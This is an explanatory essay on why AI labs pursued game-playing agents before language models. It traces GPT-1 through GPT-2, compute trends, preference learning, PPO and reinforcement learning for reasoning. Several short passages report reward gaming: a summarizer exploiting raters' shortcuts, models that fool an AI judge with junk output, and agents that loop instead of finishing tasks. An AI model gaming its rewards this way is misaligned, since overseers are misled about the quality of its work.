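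The two systems had shown that self-play could win games. In January 2018 OpenAI's system was a bot for one-against-one Dota, since the five-player system was not ready. Brockman recognized that current methods needed far more experience than a person does, a major gap that he expected to overcome.

He also listed the field's main achievements of the previous five years. He named AlphaZero and the Dota bot as the two major demonstrations of working systems, followed by eight other breakthroughs, including AlexNet, DQN, two results in translation and several methods for generating pictures or sound. He listed no system trained only to predict text, not even OpenAI's own sentiment network.

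By then Radford was trying the Transformer, a new kind of network that Google researchers had published in June 2017. He told WIRED that he made more progress with it in two weeks than in the previous two years. A Transformer relies on attention instead of an LSTM's running summary, and it processes all the words of a training passage at once, which makes much better use of graphics processors.

ULMFiT, a method that Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published in January 2018, also influenced GPT. They trained an LSTM language model on general text, then on text from the target subject, and finally to classify documents. One of them recalls on Hacker News that Radford described the paper as a big "omg" moment and said he set to work on GPT right away. Radford was already training language models in 2017, so ULMFiT probably encouraged him to continue rather than giving him the original idea.

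Pearce gives a popular account of this history, describing a gradual and "somewhat accidental" realization that models trained to predict text could do much more than supply useful internal representations. In the same comment, ULMFiT's creator replies, in effect, that it was no accident, because he had wanted to build generally capable language systems this way from the start. Both accounts can be true. Some people planned to pre-train one model and adapt it to many tasks, but it was much less obvious that a model could do new tasks without being adapted at all.

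GPT-1, released in June 2018, had 117 million weights and was trained on about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure novels. After fine-tuning, it narrowly beat the specialized systems on average. In the WIRED profile, excerpted by Longreads, Radford remembers a late night at the office when he kept naming things he was sure the model could not do, quickly wrote a test for each, and found that it could more or less do them.

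Judging by the emails, Dota caused more excitement at the time than GPT-1. On April 23, 2018, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, summarized a conversation with Altman. She reported that the five-player bot was doing better than expected, and that its sharp improvement was apparently making people inside the company worry that general AI would arrive sooner than they had thought. Her email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* but not in OpenAI's own selection. It is secondhand evidence about unnamed employees, but Altman had no obvious reason to invent the worry, and the emails contain no similar reaction to GPT-1.

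### From Altman's update to GPT-2

Altman sent Musk another update on December 17, 2018, ten months after Musk left the board. He wrote that OpenAI planned a final Dota tournament on the unrestricted game in early 2019, and would then call "model-free" reinforcement learning complete. Model-free methods, like the one behind the Dota bot, learn without predicting what their actions will lead to. He also expected the robot hand to handle a Rubik's Cube, pen tricks and rotating balls in the same quarter as the tournament.

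Altman turned to language only after this, writing that OpenAI was "also making fast progress on language". He hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot in 2019. The order suggests that language was still not the main project, but we can't judge from it how far behind language was. OpenAI has blacked out the next passage, which may have contained much stronger claims about language. The next readable sentence is about using "this unsupervised learning" to build models that can do hard things.

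OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, about 13 times as many as GPT-1. It learned from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved of. Radford had found Reddit's comments useless in his first experiment, but its users' recommendations were an easy way to find decent writing on almost any subject.

This time OpenAI tested the model on tasks without fine-tuning it, which researchers call zero-shot testing. To get a summary, the researchers gave GPT-2 an article followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read". People on the web often write a summary after these letters, so a summary was a likely continuation. For translation, they gave it a few sentences, each joined to its translation by an equals sign, and then an untranslated sentence and another equals sign.

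| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the last word of a passage | 63.2% | 59.2% for the best earlier system |
| Decide what a pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 63.7% for Trinh and Le's language models |
| Answer a series of questions about a passage (F1) | 55 | About 89 for people |
| Translate French into English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired sentences |
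| Answer factual questions from memory | 4.1% | 30 to 50% for systems that search documents |

Most of these scores were too low for any practical use, and GPT-2's summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. It translated and recalled facts poorly compared with specialized systems, but nobody had trained it for any of these tasks. Its limited ability in French was especially surprising because OpenAI had tried to remove non-English pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. Scores on several tasks also rose steadily with the size of the model.

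GPT-2 fulfilled Altman's hope for short stories reasonably well. Its most famous sample, which OpenAI picked from ten attempts, was a news report about a herd of English-speaking unicorns. A good dialogue bot took almost four years. The Dota match took place in April 2019 on a restricted version of the game, and the cube result was also late.

In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI's new for-profit company. The draft credited the laboratory with breakthroughs in "reinforcement learning, robotics, and language", in that order. In OpenAI's 2025 anniversary post, Altman named three foundational results from 2017: the Dota bot, the sentiment detector, and learning from human preferences. He wrote that with the sentiment detector OpenAI saw a language model "undeniably learn semantics rather than just syntax". The post does not mention robots. His list is a sensible history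 of what mattered in the end, but it would be a poor guide to what OpenAI told its main funder in the summer of 2017.

### What other researchers expected

In the same weeks that OpenAI announced its goals, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, were surveying researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They received 352 responses, from about a fifth of the people they asked. On average, the respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. They also estimated when AI would reach 32 particular milestones:

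| Milestone | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots could not do this by 2022 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | AlphaStar beat nearly everyone by 2019, but not the best professionals |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Probably reached on time |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | A language model trained on code could do this in 2021 |
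| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 beat the human baseline on 57 games in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | A language model outscored them on past problems in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Language models proved such theorems in 2026, often with human guidance |

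The respondents expected AI to master games only a few years before essays, so experts did not consider language hopeless in the medium term. They were far too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about laundry, which they expected AI to master decades before the Putnam competition. Sutskever had been too optimistic about both robots and theorems.

Only a few dozen people in Grace and colleagues' survey gave forecasts for each milestone (24 for StarCraft and 42 for the essay). Small changes in wording also made a large difference. The forecast was 45 years when respondents were asked about machines doing every task, and 122 years when they were asked about every occupation. Respondents were asked when AI would reach each milestone but not how, so their answers don't show which route they would have chosen.

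### Open Philanthropy's grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about the risks of advanced AI, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years without taking a position on games or language as routes to general AI. The foundation mainly wanted to influence how the laboratory dealt with safety and governance, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

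Karnofsky's reaction to OpenAI's plans that September fits this motive. Zilis reported to Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was irked by the idea of OpenAI becoming a for-profit company and might offer substantially more money if it remained a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not promised anything. The grant was a bet that OpenAI would become important, and is very weak evidence of which projects the foundation expected to succeed.

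### Which systems used the most computing power

In May 2018, a month before GPT-1, OpenAI's *AI and compute* estimated how much computation had gone into training well-known AI systems since 2012. It found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. It measured computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations.

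Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That is about 18 doublings, which take a little over five years at 3.4 months each. Doubling every two years, as in the usual version of Moore's law, would have produced about sevenfold growth.

The two largest runs on the chart, AlphaGo Zero followed by AlphaZero, both used self-play. Other large runs included a search for better image-recognition networks, Google's translation system and OpenAI's one-against-one Dota bot. The chart included no plain language model. GPT-1 needed about one petaflop/s-day, according to OpenAI, while AlphaGo Zero had used well over a thousand.

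Self-play could use so much computation because a program could always generate more training data by playing more games, whereas a network trained on labeled pictures soon ran out of new ones. The introduction to the chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, listed data as one of three drivers of progress and described it as "either supervised data or interactive environments". Ordinary text is neither, although there was already far more of it than any model had used. A reader of the chart in May 2018 could reasonably have concluded that the next big advance would also come from agents in simulated worlds.

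Some outside readers questioned whether the growth in compute could last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called it "astoundingly fast" and calculated that experiments would become unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years. Growth slowed much sooner than that, and the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, according to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*.

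AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, used an exceptionally large amount of computation for its time. GPT-3, a very large language model from 2020, used only about twice as much.

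## Whether the bets were mistakes

Some people who worked on game-playing agents now think the field had the right goal but tried to reach it in the wrong order, while others think language models are the detour. The work may also have been necessary groundwork, or a reasonable choice given the computers of the time.

### Agents before language models

Karpathy thinks the field took up agents and language models in the wrong order. In October 2025 he told Patel that the field had gone through three phases: networks trained for one task, then a first round of agents, then language models. In his view, people who worked on agents in the second phase were trying to "get the full thing too early".

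He argues that the early agents lacked good representations, the internal numbers in which a network encodes what it sees. An agent on an airline's website needs to recognize that the box marked "From" is for a city. A model trained on text has learned what such labels usually mean, but an agent without that training has to learn it from a reward it almost never gets.

While at OpenAI, Karpathy doubted that games would lead to general AI and wanted an agent that could do an accountant's work. But his own project on operating web pages also failed, so choosing more realistic tasks would not have been enough.

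Greg Brockman's recollections support this view. He told Stratechery that in November 2015, before OpenAI launched, its founders imagined training one AI on screen pixels, keyboard and mouse until it could help with any task on a computer. He thinks this only became practical in 2026 with Astra, OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 graphics processors. But Brockman was promoting Astra at the time, and Astra had both a better starting point and far more computing power than the agents of 2016. AlphaStar is a cleaner comparison, because the same program played much worse when trained without recordings of human games.

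Karpathy explains why the agents failed to become general, but to call the work a misstep, one must also show that researchers had a better option at the time.

### What games contributed to chat models

Two of the methods behind ChatGPT came out of research on games and simulated robots. One was a way of learning from human preferences, for tasks where nobody can write down a good reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of scrambling an egg. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Shane Legg. Their method repeats three steps:

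1. The agent acts, and a program picks pairs of video clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip, which takes three to five seconds.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as its reward.

If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, its predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

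P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, this gives 0.73. If the person actually prefers the second clip, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂.

With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. The agent did better than one trained on the real score in the racing game Enduro, but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a backflip, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

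People had to keep giving feedback as the agent improved. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

The other method was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for Dota 2 and the robot hand. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to reuse each batch of experience several times without changing the policy so much that it broke. For each action, PPO maximizes:

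min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

- ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.
- A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result in that situation.
- The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2.

Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 2. Raising the probability to 0.12 makes ρ 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it to 0.15 makes ρ 1.5, but clipping keeps the objective at 2.4, so going past 0.12 doesn't increase the objective on this batch.

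On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random play was 0 and the best result was 1, PPO averaged 0.82. Without clipping it averaged −0.39, worse than random play. On Atari, PPO learned fastest in 30 of 49 games, but a more complicated algorithm had the better final score in 28. PPO's main attraction was probably its simplicity and reliability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) quotes OpenAI as saying that PPO had become its default algorithm "because of its ease of use and good performance".

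OpenAI then applied preference learning to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people compared a language model's passages instead of video clips. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the model's writing style. With 60,000, it learned to summarize articles, but it mostly copied whole sentences, and the researchers suspected that it was exploiting the raters' shortcuts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones and to those of much larger models without this training. John Schulman, the PPO paper's first author, went on to lead the creation of ChatGPT, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*.

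The research on games was useful for chat models, but this doesn't justify everything laboratories spent on games. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent on preferences cost about $25 in computing and $36 in wages, a tiny effort compared with the Dota project, which used 45,000 years of play. Their original experiments also did not use PPO. The Dota project contributed experience in running very large training jobs and evidence that existing methods kept improving with scale. OpenAI would probably have needed some large project to learn this, but the project did not have to involve a game.

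#### Whether preference learning was a reason to build GPT-2

According to an account that circulated in 2025, preference learning was a motive for scaling up GPT-2. The account relies mainly on Dario Amodei, who led the safety team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. In a conversation with Anthropic's other founders, he said that "the whole reason" for scaling the models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough to learn from human feedback.

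Amodei gave a similar reason in 2019, when he told the journalist Karen Hao that his team wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with", and GPT-1 was too limited for that. He had also managed Paul Christiano during the first preference project. Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he had considered using artificial feedback, but that Amodei persuaded him to use real people from the start.

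But "the whole reason" is too strong. In the same conversation, Anthropic's Chris Olah added that the safety team also wanted to forecast trends in AI so that others would take it seriously, and Amodei agreed. Alec Radford had his own reasons for training language models, and had published the sentiment network two months before the first preference paper. Amodei also believed in scale more generally. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his early memo on the subject, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", wasn't about language models in particular. (He dates his hypothesis to 2017 but remembers writing the memo just after GPT-1 came out, which was in 2018, so his recollections may not be exact.)

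Preference learning was therefore one of several motives. The method first worked on Atari games and simulated robots, so research on agents helped produce the language models that overtook it.

### What a language model could have shown in 2015

If researchers could not have trained a convincing language model in 2015, it is hard to blame them for working on something else. A standard approximation gives the computation for training a language model:

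operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word-pieces read in training

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion word-pieces, which took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations. The table shows how long such runs would have taken on 100 good graphics cards from 2015. Each card cost about $1,000 and could do about 6 trillion operations per second. The calculation assumes that the cards achieve a third of that speed and divide the work perfectly.

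| Model | Weights | Training operations | Time on 100 cards of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment network (2017) | 86 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | About a day |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 5 days |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | About 10²¹ | 2 months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ | 50 years |

The figure for GPT-2 is rough because it assumes the model went through its text ten times, which is a guess, as OpenAI did not publish the number. A more recent recipe for reproducing GPT-2, listed in Gwern's *‘GPT-2’ directory*, takes 24 hours on eight modern chips and costs $672. At full speed, those chips could do about 7 × 10²⁰ operations in a day, so 10²¹ is at least the right order of magnitude.

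A lack of computing power is thus a good excuse for not building GPT-3, which took about 15,000 times as much computation as the sentiment network. Google might have been able to buy enough cards, but training one network on thousands of cards requires them to exchange results constantly. Self-play is easier to spread across many chips, since most of them can play separate games. This helps to explain how AlphaGo Zero, three years before GPT-3, could use about half as much computation.

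Cost is a poor excuse for not building the smaller models sooner. Many laboratories could have afforded to train the sentiment network and GPT-1 in 2015, and a rich one could have afforded GPT-2. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei described the cost of early models as "academic grant budget level".

Researchers in 2015 did lack the Transformer. A recurrent network trained with the same number of operations as a Transformer would have learned less, particularly from long passages. Researchers also had no particular reason to expect that a hundred times more computation would turn a sentiment detector into a model that could attempt translation. Recurrent networks at the time wrote nonsense, while agents were visibly learning to play games.

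Even GPT-3 did not convince everyone. Gwern wrote soon afterwards that its announcement "appears to have sunk almost without a trace". Most large companies made language models their main project only after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. If many experts were unmoved by GPT-3, a modest demonstration in 2015 would probably have changed few plans.

It was reasonable to make agents the main bet in 2015. It is harder to defend how few resources went to language modeling, since the sentiment network needed only four graphics cards for a month. A laboratory could have trained several such networks a year, on different kinds of text and at different sizes, to find out whether the results kept improving, without giving up any of its work on games.

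### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

From 2024, reinforcement learning became central again, now as a way to improve language models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known example. The basic procedure is simple:

1. Take a pre-trained language model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check.
2. Have the model write several attempts at each problem, including its reasoning.
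3. Check each attempt, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code the model wrote.
4. Adjust the weights so that the successful attempts become more probable and the failed ones less probable.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of this training in its paper on DeepSeek-R1. It used a simplified relative of PPO that compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

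advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

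DeepSeek first tried this on a pre-trained model without showing it examples of good reasoning. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. When the model answered each problem 64 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, the score was 86.7 percent. The model also learned to write longer solutions and to go back and check its steps. The finished version, R1, had further training, partly to make its reasoning readable, and scored 79.8 percent.

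The starting score of 15.6 percent matters because a model that solves a problem with that probability has about a 93 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so it nearly always has something to learn from. A network with random weights would write strings of random symbols. Even if its output were limited to whole numbers from 0 to 999, the range of AIME answers, it would be right about once in a thousand attempts, and rewarding a lucky guess would teach it nothing about mathematics. DeepSeek's starting model had 671 billion weights and had been trained on 14.8 trillion word-pieces, which presumably included many worked solutions.

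By DeepSeek's figures, turning the base model into R1 took about 147,000 hours of processor time, roughly 5 percent of the 2.8 million hours used to train the base model. That small share fits LeCun's picture of reinforcement learning as the cherry on the cake, but the additional training raised the model's AIME score by more than 50 percentage points.

By 2026 language models with reinforcement learning were producing new mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*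 (2026). No human text contained this proof, so the model had done more than repeat what people had written. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It is hard to tell from outside how much of the model's part came from reinforcement learning and how much from pre-training.

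These results vindicate an important part of what DeepMind and OpenAI believed in the 2010s, that trial and error with a reliable reward can take a machine well beyond the examples it started from and works better with more computation. But every one of these systems started with human text, so the results don't support the belief that an agent could become general by starting from random behavior in a simulated world.

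The old problems with rewards also remain. Patel introduces his interview with Karpathy by saying that Karpathy will explain why reinforcement learning is terrible, "but everything else is much worse". Karpathy complains that it usually checks only the final answer. If a model takes three wrong turns and still arrives at the right number, training makes the wrong turns more likely too. Laboratories can have another language model judge each step, but a model trained against such a judge for long enough learns to produce bad answers that the judge scores highly. Karpathy describes a judge that gave full marks to a solution ending in "dhdhdhdh". A similar flaw in the reward led the boat to keep hitting the same targets instead of finishing its race.

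### Human text as a detour

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton draw a different conclusion from the return of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they divide recent AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, agents learned from reward in games. In the era of human data, models learned to imitate people. In the coming era of experience, Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

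They argue that imitation will not be enough, because the human text good enough to improve a strong model is running out and does not contain theorems or inventions that no one has come up with yet. They also think human judgment limits what a model can learn from feedback, because a person who rates an idea before anyone has tried it may reject one that would have worked. In their example, an agent trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have had to test its ideas against the world to do better.

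Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for writing formal proofs, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. But AlphaProof still learned from human data first, and DeepMind built it on a pre-trained language model.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents from the era of simulation "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, and they credit human data with making models general. But they regret that the field largely gave up the ability to discover new knowledge, as AlphaZero had done in chess, and they want to combine that ability with generality.

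To extend reinforcement learning beyond games and mathematics, they propose rewards based on measurements in the world. A health assistant's reward might combine a user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's might be the user's exam results. The system would also adjust the reward according to how satisfied the user said they were. This makes reinforcement learning possible for many more tasks, but it doesn't make the rewards reliable. A tutor that learns to raise exam results may drill the user on likely questions and never teach conversation. The user may notice this and complain, or may be so pleased with the grade that they report no problem.

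Sutton is more dismissive of language models when he speaks for himself. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence and that training on synthetic data is "a big mistake". He and Javed, his former student, argue that an agent has to keep learning because the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator. A language model's weights normally stop changing when its training ends.

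Both men have since founded companies on these ideas:

- Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first round of investment ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that three of the people it hired had worked on AlphaStar. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning opposed to large language models.
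- Sutton left Keen, the company of the game programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab with Javed. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, they want to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

The money shows that investors have confidence in Silver, whose record is outstanding, but it is not evidence that the method will work. A general agent that learned without human text would be strong evidence for Sutton's view.

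Sutton takes animal learning as his model, since a squirrel learns without text. Karpathy answered in the interview with Patel that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run after its mother a few minutes after birth, too soon to have learned this by trial and error. Evolution built in the ability over a very long time, and nobody knows how to rerun evolution on a computer. Karpathy calls pre-training on text a "crappy evolution", a practical way to get a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

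Patel objected that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to specify all the connections in a brain, so evolution must mostly provide a way of learning, whereas pre-training provides knowledge. Karpathy replied that pre-training does both, because the model memorizes facts but also learns general procedures for solving problems. He thinks it might work better with fewer of the facts. His reply is a persuasive defense of pre-training as a practical method, but it leaves open whether someone could find a learning procedure as good as the one evolution produced, which is what Sutton is trying to do.

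### The Bitter Lesson

Both sides of this argument cite the same short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more and more computation had always proved most effective in the end. Researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, then stopped helping, and eventually held back progress.

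Sutton's examples include chess, where a program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton thinks two methods, search and learning, can use unlimited computation, and he mentions self-play as a form of learning.

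The essay came out on March 13, 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, but it doesn't mention language models. Later articles presented GPT-4 and Grok 3, two large language models, as further wins for its argument, and Cook writes in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* of finding the essay through those articles. The Decoder describes it as foundational for reinforcement learning, including AlphaGo and the newer reasoning models.

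The essay clearly counts against some bets of the 2010s. SEMPRE's handwritten rules and BiDAF's special layers for reading comprehension are the kind of design it warns about. But the essay doesn't settle the choice between self-play and text, because both rely on general learning methods and improve with more computation.

Sutton's last paragraph is less favorable to language models. He wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a language model contains much of what people have discovered. But his historical examples are of knowledge that researchers built in by hand. Nobody built French grammar into GPT-2, which learned it by a general method from a small amount of stray French text. The more serious problem for language models is that useful text is limited, while an agent can always generate more experience.

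AlphaGo Zero did better at Go without human games, whereas AlphaStar did worse at StarCraft II without them. These are the best precedents for Sutton's side and the other side, respectively. The results probably differ because random play in Go soon produces a winner, which gives the agent something to learn from. In StarCraft, and even more in ordinary office work, an agent without human examples would spend nearly all its time on pointless actions.
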